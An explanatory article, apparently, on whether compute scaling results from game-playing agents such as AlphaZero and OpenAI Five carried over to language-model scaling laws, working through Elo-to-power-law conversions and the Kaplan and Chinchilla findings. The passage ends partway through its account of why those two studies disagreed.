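# Did the scaling laws of game-playing agents carry over to language models?

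## What would it mean for a scaling law to carry over from games to language?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a system will perform from its size, the amount of data it learns from, or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to small training runs and extrapolate to a run that is too expensive to repeat. The best-known scaling laws describe large language models, which are the neural networks behind chatbots and learn by predicting text.

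Game-playing systems had already grown stronger with more computation before scaling laws became famous. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, after ten months of training described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). Language models then improved in a similar-looking way. Whether the scaling laws carried over depends on what "carried over" means, and defining that requires some vocabulary.

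### What gets scaled

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, and a model's size is how many it has. OpenAI Five had about 159 million parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion.

A language model's data are text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a game-playing agent, the data are moments of play, such as board positions or video game frames.

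Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at roughly six operations per parameter per token: two to run the network forward and produce a prediction, and four to work back from the error and correct the parameters. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. With a fixed compute budget, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. The compute-optimal model size is the one that performs best for that budget, and it lies between a huge model trained on little text and a tiny one trained on a great deal.

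Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of text that was fixed before training began. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts, receives a reward, and changes so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. Its data come from its own behaviour, so they shift as it improves. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, give this difference as a reason to suspect that RL follows its own scaling laws.

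Reward can also arrive late. In pretraining, a language model is corrected immediately on every token, while a Dota 2 agent makes about 20,000 decisions before the game is won or lost. OpenAI added smaller rewards along the way, such as for collecting resources. The delay between an action and its reward is, roughly, what is usually called the horizon length.

Self-play is RL in which the opponent is a copy of the agent. The standard case is AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) summarizes its method. A tree search looks ahead from each position and finds better moves than the network would choose on its own. The network plays against itself using this search, then trains on those games, which makes the next round of search stronger. The process starts from random play and uses no human games. OpenAI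 Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

"Training compute" covers different work in self-play than in pretraining. In the AlphaZero experiments in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022), the network ran forward about 2,000 times for every backward pass, so nearly all the compute went into producing data. Neumann and Gros therefore counted only the compute used to play the games, not the compute used to learn from them. In pretraining, the data already exist, and the six operations per parameter per token are used to learn from them.

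Systems also use compute after training, each time someone runs them. This test-time compute goes to tree search in a board game, or to longer reasoning in a language model. The scaling laws discussed here mostly hold it fixed.

### Power laws, exponents and coefficients

Most scaling laws are power laws, relations of the form y = a·x^b. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + b·log x, so a power law plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent b is the line's slope, and the coefficient a sets its height.

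The formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for model size works as a small example. Rewritten in this form, it is roughly

loss = 11.5 × (number of parameters)^(−0.076)

where the loss is a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. At 100 million parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.83. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), about 0.95, which brings it to 2.68. At a billion parameters it is 2.38. The factor of 0.95 per doubling is the same wherever one starts, and that is the useful property of a power law as well as the expensive one: the first tenfold step costs 900 million extra parameters, and the next improvement in the same proportion costs nine billion.

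Changes in engineering seem to affect a scaling law's coefficients but not its exponent. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured error against the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Better network designs lowered the whole line on a log-log plot without making it steeper, so the exponent, which sets the slope, seemed to depend on the problem. The coefficients, which set the level of the line, depend partly on how the software cuts text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues say their own coefficients have no fundamental meaning, so nobody should expect a Go program to share them.

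Power laws also cannot hold indefinitely. Text is not fully predictable even in principle, so Hoffmann and colleagues add a constant to their formula for the loss to represent this randomness. In board games, the limit is perfect play.

### Why the two fields keep score differently

The error measure for text is cross-entropy loss. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text that it has not seen. An overall loss of 2.83 corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of about 6%, and 2.38 to about 9%.

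This measure moves smoothly, which is largely why the fitted lines look so clean. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) points out that RL generally has no equivalent. The obvious substitute is the episode score, the total reward from one play of the game, but it can rise unevenly as an agent improves. The paper's example is StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter that gives 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The scoring rules therefore cause a bend in the graph of score against compute.

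One solution is to measure performance in compute instead of score. Hilton and colleagues define an agent's *intrinsic performance* as the least compute that any model in its family needs to reach the same score. For example, if training a model in the family to score 15 at StarPilot takes at least 10^16 FLOP, an agent that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10^16 FLOP.

Two-player games have a better measure, the Elo rating, which comes from chess. A raw win rate means little because it depends on the opponent. Elo ratings are chosen so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Elo has weaknesses that cross-entropy lacks. Ratings are relative, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no predictions, and researchers have to choose a zero point. Jones set perfect play to zero, while Zheng and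 colleagues set random play to zero. Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, so the ratings are worthless in rock-paper-scissors, where this assumption fails.

Researchers can also extend Elo to single-player games. Zheng and colleagues had every pair of agents play the same reserved set of levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. In StarPilot and in Craftax, a game of exploration and combat, the resulting ratings extrapolated to larger training runs much better than the episode score did. However, such a rating measures an agent relative to the others in the experiment, so it doesn't directly measure how well the agent plays the game.

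Neumann and Gros tried using a loss for board games too. They generated a test set with a program that solves positions exactly, and measured how far their networks' outputs were from the correct answers. This loss was a poor guide to which agents won more games.

Research on RL for language models also uses the pass rate, the share of test problems (usually in mathematics or programming) that a model solves. The pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so a rising power law must eventually fail to describe it. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fit an S-shaped curve instead.

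### From Elo to a power law

Elo ratings are already logarithms, and this has hidden some power laws from view. The derivation is short; Neumann and Gros set it out in full. Give each player a positive number, its playing strength, such that

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

A player twice as strong as its opponent therefore wins two games in three. The Elo rating is this number on a logarithmic scale:

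rating = 400 · log10(strength).

A strength ratio of 10 gives a rating gap of 400, which is the 10-to-1 rule again.

Now suppose that an agent's rating rises by s points every time its training compute grows tenfold. Then rating = s · log10(compute) + constant. Dividing by 400 and undoing the logarithm gives

strength = constant × compute^(s/400).

A straight line on a graph of Elo against the logarithm of compute is thus a power law in playing strength, with exponent s/400. Take s = 400. The exponent is 1 and strength is proportional to compute, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute is twice as strong and wins two thirds of the time. Other slopes work the same way:

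| Elo points per tenfold compute | Exponent of playing strength | Wins against half the compute | Wins against a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 59% | 76% |
| 400 | 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 500 | 1.25 | 70% | 95% |

The last row is close to what Jones measured in the board game Hex. He summarized his result by saying that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of games, but that win rate strictly corresponds to a slope of 400. Neumann and Gros put the exponent in his data at about 1.3. The single-player slopes that Zheng and colleagues found, 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, convert to exponents of about 0.60 and 0.56.

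The scaling exponents for games and language cannot be compared directly because they describe different quantities. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, a language model's loss, which measures prediction error, falls as compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.05. A Hex agent's strength, measured by its odds of beating a rival, rises with an exponent above 1. Neither quantity can be converted into the other, so the gap between the exponents does not mean that games scale twenty times better.

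### Three things "carried over" could mean

People who say that scaling carried over from games to language may be making a claim about history, mathematics or ability. Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false.

The historical claim is that people saw game agents improve with compute and so became more willing to invest in large language models. The big game projects ran from 2016 to 2019. The main papers on language scaling laws appeared between 2017 and 2022, fitted laws for game agents followed from 2021, and large-scale RL on the reasoning of language models dates from 2024. Language researchers in 2020 therefore had no fitted game formula to borrow, and whatever they took from games was informal. Researchers did carry formulas from language to games. Jones built on the language laws and credits Jared Kaplan with suggesting one of his experiments.

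Testimony, especially from the time, would be evidence for the historical claim, as would budgets and staff moves. Scott Gray is an author of both the Dota 2 paper and the Kaplan paper, which shows how the lesson could have reached language research but hardly shows that it was decisive. The evidence would also have to rule out the possibility that language researchers reached the same conclusion from their own data. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found power laws in 2017 without help from games, and they cite a 2001 language experiment whose results already seemed to follow one.

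The mathematical claim is that the same kind of formula holds in both fields, perhaps with the same constants. A good fit to existing points is weak evidence for this, because many curves look straight over a short range. Successful prediction is stronger evidence, and Zheng and colleagues centre their study on it, checking forecasts against runs with up to a hundred times the compute of those they fitted. Comparing the constants requires a quantity that means the same thing in both fields, and the best candidate is the compute-optimal model size. Researchers in both fields can express it in parameters and FLOP, without using loss or Elo, so they can compare the exponent and even the coefficient.

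Hilton and colleagues' equation has essentially the same form as Kaplan's, with intrinsic performance in place of loss. Some of this agreement comes from the choice of performance measure. Intrinsic performance is defined in units of compute, so the best agents automatically fall on a straight line against compute. The experiments could have refuted only the rest of the equation, which describes how model size and amount of play combine.

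The claim about ability is that what a system gains from scale in games is useful outside them. A scaling law for a single game can't settle this, however well it fits, because it measures performance only on the game the agent trained on. The evidence has to come from transfer tests, in which researchers train an agent on one game, give it a different task, and compare it with a similar agent that never had the first training. Kaplan and colleagues ran a mild version of this test on language models. On kinds of text the models had not trained on, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it improved in step with the loss on familiar text. For a game agent, the comparable step might be a new map, a new set of rules, or a task that isn't a game. OpenAI Five played a version of Dota 2 with 17 of the 117 available heroes, so the nearest such test for it was the parts of Dota 2 which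 that version left out.

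## What did the large game projects teach the people who built language models?

The claim that games led to large language models rests on a few systems from 2017 to 2019: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in board games, OpenAI Five in Dota 2, and AlphaStar in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each used an unusual amount of computation for its time and reached professional level or better. It is harder to establish what their builders concluded about scale, and whether anyone acted on them in language research.

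### Go, chess and StarCraft

DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but AlphaGo Zero used none. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that AlphaGo Zero overtook the original after 36 hours of self-play, while the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the swings in performance and sudden forgetting that earlier researchers had reported.

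AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while the version that played Lee Sedol needed 48. The four-TPU figure almost certainly describes the machine that played the matches, not the hardware used for training, so it is weak evidence against the importance of scale. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero played on the same four-TPU machine, but its training used more than 5,000 TPUs.

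AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train its network on them. Training ran for 700,000 steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions in total. AlphaZero passed the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours and the shogi program Elmo in under two. In Go, it took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. Because one general method overtook specialised programs in three games, the result showed the method's generality as much as the effect of compute.

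AlphaStar is weaker evidence for the benefits of scale because its builders changed so much at once. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a combination of new and existing techniques, including imitation of human players and training in a league of agents, some of which trained specifically to beat certain others. bit-tech reported that the league for the preliminary version of January 2019 ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent, and that each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years. The final version used 384 TPUs for 44 days (The Register, 2019), which would cost about $3.2 million at Google's public prices. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), it was the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game. That result doesn't show how much of the success came from the compute and how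 much from the human games or the league training.

### How OpenAI Five trained

People who say that games taught the lesson of scale usually have OpenAI's Dota project in mind. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight each other, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. Berner and colleagues controlled a team's five heroes with five copies of one network. Every fourth frame, each copy received about 16,000 numbers describing what a human player could have seen, and chose one of at least 8,000 possible actions. Hand-written rules handled some decisions, such as which items to buy.

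The network was mostly an LSTM, which carries a memory from one step to the next and was also a standard design for language models at the time. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), already existed too. It makes rewarded actions more likely while limiting how much a single update can change the agent's behaviour.

The new part was the machinery around them. Ordinary processors ran thousands of games at about half speed, and one group of graphics processors (GPUs) ran the network to choose the actions. The game machines sent their data after about every half minute of play. A second group of GPUs used those data to update the parameters, and after every 32 updates it published a new version of the network for the game machines to collect. At the peak, 1,536 GPUs each worked on 120 sequences of 16 moments, so a single update used 2.9 million moments of play.

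During the ten months of training, Dota's publisher changed the game and OpenAI changed the network. Restarting training each time was impractical, so the team used a method it called surgery, which copied the old parameters into the new network so that the agent played as well as before. To enlarge a layer, for example, the team gave the new units random incoming weights but set their outgoing weights to zero, which left the network's behaviour unchanged until training resumed. The team performed surgery more than twenty times. One operation in August 2018 enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters.

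By its match against the world champions, OG, in April 2019, OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of training compute. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, so the total was about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a ninth of the compute later used to train Chinchilla. This count covers only the updates to the network. The GPUs that chose the actions cost about as much as the updates, and so did the processors that ran the games.

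OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0. The following week OpenAI let the public play it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting games that its opponents abandoned. It lost 42 games to 29 different teams.

### What scale did for the Dota agent

When OpenAI announced the project in 2018, it wrote that researchers, itself included, had generally believed long games would require fundamentally new advances, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent sets itself subgoals. After the victory, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it too had expected to need such ideas and was surprised to find that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale." An experiment by Berner and colleagues supports the view that existing methods can handle long games. When they continued training a skilled agent to take account of rewards up to 6 to 12 minutes away, it won more often.

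OpenAI supported its statement about scale by comparing two versions of OpenAI Five. In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two matches at The International, Dota's annual championship. In April 2019 it beat the champions, and OpenAI attributed the change to eight times more training compute. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August version.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The team enlarged the network three days after the losses at The International, and over the following months it also gave the agent new information about the game and new actions. Only the larger network is a form of scale. OpenAI also warned that it had measured the 99.9% win rate on the current version of Dota, which put the older agent at a disadvantage because it had trained on an earlier version.

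In a more careful test in the 2019 paper, Berner and colleagues trained several agents from scratch for about a week each, varying the batch size, which is the number of moments of play in each update. They doubled the machines whenever they doubled the batch, so the runs with larger batches used more data. They compared how long the agents took to reach a given rating on TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo.

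A batch eight times larger reached the chosen rating about 2.5 times as fast. The researchers had hoped for a proportional speedup, which would have been eightfold. Doubling the number of machines therefore raised the speed by about 36% on average, and the faster run used about 3.2 times as much compute to reach the same skill. The researchers suspected that larger batches would help more later in training, since the benefit was already greater at higher ratings, but they had tested only the early part. They also had not retuned the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, for each batch size.

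Two further experiments showed how easily the extra compute could be wasted. Learning slowed significantly when data reached the optimizer about eight network versions late, a delay of a few minutes. Training on each moment two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and training on it eight times could prevent the agent from ever playing competently. Berner and colleagues concluded that high-quality data mattered even more than the amount of compute.

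After the victory, the team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the code and the game. Rerun took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The agent trained with more compute was therefore the weaker of the two. Rerun did better because the team had spent ten months learning how to set up the problem, and because repeated surgery had left OpenAI Five stuck at a lower level. Scale was necessary for the result, but much of the first run's compute went toward the team's learning rather than the agent's.

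### Why none of this was a scaling law

Each project published graphs of its agent getting stronger during training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* plots Elo ratings against training steps, and Berner and colleagues plot TrueSkill against compute. These are learning curves, which each follow a single agent through training. Researchers fit a scaling law of the kind later used to describe language models by training models of different sizes with different amounts of compute, keeping everything else the same, and finding the best result for each compute budget. A learning curve can't show whether a model half the size would have done just as well, or whether the improvement will stop because the model is too small.

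None of the large projects ran such a family of experiments, presumably because of the expense. Berner and colleagues wrote that even four variants at OpenAI Five's scale would have been prohibitively expensive. Their curve also has two problems. They rated the old versions of the agent under the final rules, which favoured the newer ones, and the curve bends at about 600 petaflop/s-days, around the time that a new action and a new edition of Dota were introduced. OpenAI researchers later fitted a scaling law to a one-against-one version of Dota 2.

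### The case for an influence from games

Some of the evidence that games influenced language research dates from the time. *AI and Compute* (OpenAI, May 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, wrote the analysis (AI Impacts, *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, 2018). Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had also written an internal memo on compute in 2017, but the published analysis is easier to assess because it includes its data.

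The largest training runs in those data were for games. Carey (2018) explained in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the 300,000-fold figure compares AlphaGo Zero with AlexNet, an image classifier. The chart also includes AlphaZero and OpenAI's first Dota bot, alongside systems for translation and speech. Amodei and Hernandez measured the compute used in training, not how well the systems performed. They also cautioned that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms. The game projects in the chart showed that a laboratory would pay for a training run as large as AlphaGo Zero's.

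*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018), written with the Dota team, provides a more technical link. The paper starts from a difference that the Dota work had helped reveal, and tries to explain why researchers could usefully train a Dota agent on batches of over a million moments, while image classifiers stopped benefiting at thousands or tens of thousands of images.

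Their explanation concerns noise. Each example in a batch suggests a slightly different change to the parameters, and the update follows the average. With few examples the average is unreliable. With very many it is already accurate, and more examples add little. Under simplifying assumptions, McCandlish and colleagues derived

progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

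where the noise scale is roughly the variation between examples divided by the squared size of their average. Suppose the noise scale is 1,000. A batch of 100 then achieves 9% of the maximum progress, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50%, and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91%. The first tenfold increase multiplies progress by 5.5, and the second by only 1.8. The useful limit, which they called the critical batch size, should therefore lie near the noise scale.

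They tested this on image classification, seven Atari games, Dota 2 and an LSTM language model, among other tasks. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, even though that size ranged from 20 examples for a simple image task to over 10 million moments for full Dota. The Dota figure is only a lower bound, because finding the actual limit would have taken too much compute.

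Kaplan and colleagues used McCandlish and colleagues' theory of critical batch size in their language laws. They had not trained most of their models at the ideal batch size, so they used the theory to work out how many steps each run would have needed with a better one. They also found that the critical batch size for transformer language models depended on the loss and not on the model's size, as the theory had predicted. This is the best-documented link between the game projects and the language laws, but it covers only a correction for batch size, not the relation between compute and performance. The theory was also not specific to games, since McCandlish and colleagues had tested it on images and text as well.

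During the Dota project, the OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor said in Y Combinator's podcast *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (November 2017) that scaling up algorithms the team had already implemented was usually the fastest way to improve. As an example, he described a colleague who spent about three months writing a Dota bot by hand, only for a reinforcement learning bot that took a week or two to engineer to beat it.

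OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman opened the same podcast by predicting that larger neural networks would behave in qualitatively different ways. His example was a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. It had also learned to recognise whether a review was positive or negative, without being explicitly trained to, while a slightly smaller model lacked the ability. He said nobody knew what a larger model would do, because OpenAI could not yet run one. Brockman was one of the leaders of the Dota project, and three months after its first bot had appeared at The International, he was already using evidence from language models to argue for larger models.

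### Power laws that owed nothing to games

The language evidence was stronger than one anecdote. In December 2017, the same month as the AlphaZero paper, Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu published the kind of controlled experiment that the game projects lacked. They divided each training set into portions, each about twice the size of the last. For every portion they trained networks of many sizes and kept the one with the lowest error on unseen data. The whole study took about 50 years of GPU time, spread over many machines. Once there were enough data to learn from, the power laws they found had these exponents:

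| Task | Exponent for error against data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600 times as much |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225 times as much |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times as much |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 9 times as much |

The last column is calculated from the exponents and assumes that each line continues. The tasks measure error differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Hestness and colleagues also found that the best model size grew predictably with the amount of data, and they proposed using such curves to forecast the compute needed to reach a given accuracy.

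Amodei, one of the people who did most to promote scale at OpenAI, had seen a version of this pattern in speech recognition before the Dota project began. He was the first author of the 2016 paper on Deep Speech 2, a speech system built at Baidu, and Hestness and colleagues cite that paper for power-law gains from increased data.

Language models also have origins outside game research. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017 for translation. In June 2018, while OpenAI Five was still playing its first matches against human teams, OpenAI released GPT-1, which applied the transformer to predicting text. The Dota team also used a tool from language research, training its agent with a software library that Scott Gray had written with Alec Radford, the lead author of GPT-1.

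Still, publishing a power law does not ensure that anyone will invest in scaling. The Baidu results could even have discouraged investment in language, where returns were the slowest of all the fields tested. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. A laboratory had to be willing to pay for a great deal of scale before the returns in language became attractive, and a success like Dota could plausibly have made a laboratory more willing.

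### How much weight Brockman's testimony can bear

Brockman made the most direct statement that the Dota project had helped in May 2026, nine years after its first bot, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* reported that he said the project had shown the company that more compute could rapidly advance AI. He said the first bot had trained on 16 processor cores, and every week the team doubled the cores "and the AI got 2x better". They kept expecting the improvement to taper off, but "it never did."

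Taken literally, this describes a power law, with an exponent of 1 if "2x better" means twice the playing strength. But Brockman didn't define the phrase, and the rest of his account fits the earlier documents only loosely. According to OpenAI's 2018 announcement, OpenAI Five trained on 128,000 cores. Going from 16 cores to 128,000 takes 13 doublings, or about three months at one a week. The project started in late December 2016 and took about a year and a half to reach that size, so the number of cores doubled weekly for at most part of that time.

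Processors were only one source of the improvement. In the 2017 podcast, Brockman described a nearly straight line of rising TrueSkill ratings on the office wall. He said some of the points came from longer training, but many came from new ideas, added features and removed components. The part of the 2026 account that The Verge reported does not mention the new ideas. In the batch-size experiment, the only controlled measurement from the full game, each doubling of the number of machines increased training speed by 36%.

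Brockman also had an interest in how the court saw the company's history. Musk accuses him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of a "long con" that exploited a charity, and Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars*. Brockman's account, in which early experiments revealed a limitless need for compute, helps to explain why a non-profit laboratory needed outside investors. But the announcements of 2018 and 2019 confirm its core claim, that scale did far more for the Dota agent than the team had expected.

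OpenAI's two 2019 accounts of its Dota work don't extend the results to language, and neither proposes a larger language model. In April, OpenAI wrote that it planned to keep working in Dota, learn from less data, and study cooperation between people and AI. Its example of the same methods succeeding elsewhere was a robotic hand. Later that year, Berner and colleagues guessed that their results would generalise to other two-team, zero-sum contests that could run in parallel on hundreds of thousands of simulators.

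The game projects may still have influenced the people who built language models, since people rarely write down what gave them confidence. Dota probably made OpenAI more willing to pay for very large training runs, and it certainly gave the company practice in running them. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that games came first and language followed. By the end of 2017, before OpenAI Five had played a match, Baidu had fitted its power laws to text and Brockman was citing a language model as his reason to build bigger ones.

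## What do the scaling laws for language models say?

Most later work on scaling in language models builds on two papers. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned its main recommendation in 2022. Other researchers have since found mistakes in both. The central quantity in both papers, the compute-optimal model size, is also the best candidate for a comparison with games, so it matters how accurately researchers have estimated it.

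### A power law for each ingredient

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They began by making one ingredient scarce at a time. For model size, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until they had almost stopped improving. For data, they gave one large model smaller and smaller portions of the text. For compute, they looked for the lowest loss that any model had reached with each budget. Each experiment gave a power law:

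| Scarce ingredient | Exponent of the loss | Fall in loss per doubling | Fall in loss per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Training tokens | −0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Training compute | −0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The last two columns follow from the exponents. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. The type of network mattered more than its shape. LSTMs, which OpenAI Five used, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

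In practice both parameters and data are limited, so Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws:

loss = [(N_c / N)^(0.076/0.103) + D_c / D]^0.103

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and N_c and D_c are fitted constants. This joint fit gave a data exponent of 0.103. With unlimited data the second term vanishes, leaving only the law for size, and with an unlimited model only the law for data remains. Otherwise, a shortage of either parameters or data reduces the benefit of adding the other. By this formula, a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to avoid losing performance from too little data.

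### The advice to build very large models

The joint formula describes models trained until they stop improving, which wastes compute when the budget is fixed. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fitted another formula, with the number of training steps in place of the amount of data, and looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss for each budget. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about five times larger and trained on only about twice as much text.

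This is because large models learn more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training a large model and stopping early, with the loss still about 10% above its eventual level, took 65% less compute than reaching the same loss by training a smaller model almost to the end. They wrote that model size may be more important than the amount of data.

Developers acted on this by making models larger without training them on much more text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both trained on roughly the same amount of text as GPT-3.

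Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their laws would eventually conflict. To avoid overfitting, data had to grow as compute to the power 0.54, twice the exponent in their recipe. With enough compute, the compute law therefore predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that the two laws would cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must fail by that point. That is 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, not much more than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla two years later.

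### Chinchilla's smaller model and larger dataset

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In their most direct experiment, they chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving each model as much text as the budget allowed. At each budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had seen too little text. The researchers estimated the best size for each budget by fitting a parabola to the losses, then fitted a line to the best sizes against compute on a log-log plot. The line's slope was 0.49, meaning that the best model size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.49. A separate estimate from whole training curves gave an exponent of 0.50.

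They also fitted one formula to all the final losses:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The constant E represents the randomness of text. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because training is finite. The published exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The best division of compute follows in a few lines. Compute is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget a 1% larger model gets 1% less text. At the best size, the gain from the larger model exactly cancels the loss from the missing text, which requires

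α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β.

As compute grows, the two sides have to shrink at the same rate. If N grows as compute to the power a, D grows as compute to the power 1 − a, so αa = β(1 − a) and

a = β / (α + β).

If α and β are equal, a is one half, and the model and its data should grow in equal proportion. The published exponents give a value of 0.45 for a, or 0.46 if the exponents are not rounded first.

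These estimates put the best model size for Gopher's training compute at 40 to 70 billion parameters, while Gopher had 280 billion. To test this, DeepMind built Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 300 billion. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large, varied test collection. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

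The test was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla was trained with a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a more precise stored copy of its parameters, and in a trial with a 680-million-parameter model those changes improved performance on their own. Chinchilla was also more likely to have seen some of the test material, because it had four times as much training text. But under Kaplan's law, a model a quarter the size would have performed much worse, and optimizer settings are unlikely to explain such a broad advantage.

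### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate. Developers usually raise it from zero during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run, so a model stopped early had not had its learning rate fully lowered. This would make short training look worse than it is.

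The explanation was reasonable but mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one suspect at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best model size changed as follows:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Compute of the network's last layer included | 0.71 |
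| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimizer tuned for each model size, with no lowering | 0.50 |

The first value is higher than Kaplan and colleagues' headline figure of 0.73 because that figure already includes a correction for batch size. Without the correction, their exponent was 0.88. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.50 without it, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it essential.

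The other changes mattered because each corrected an error that had affected small models most. The last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens, as many as some small models should have trained on in total. Each batch held half a million tokens, so small models got only a few hundred updates.

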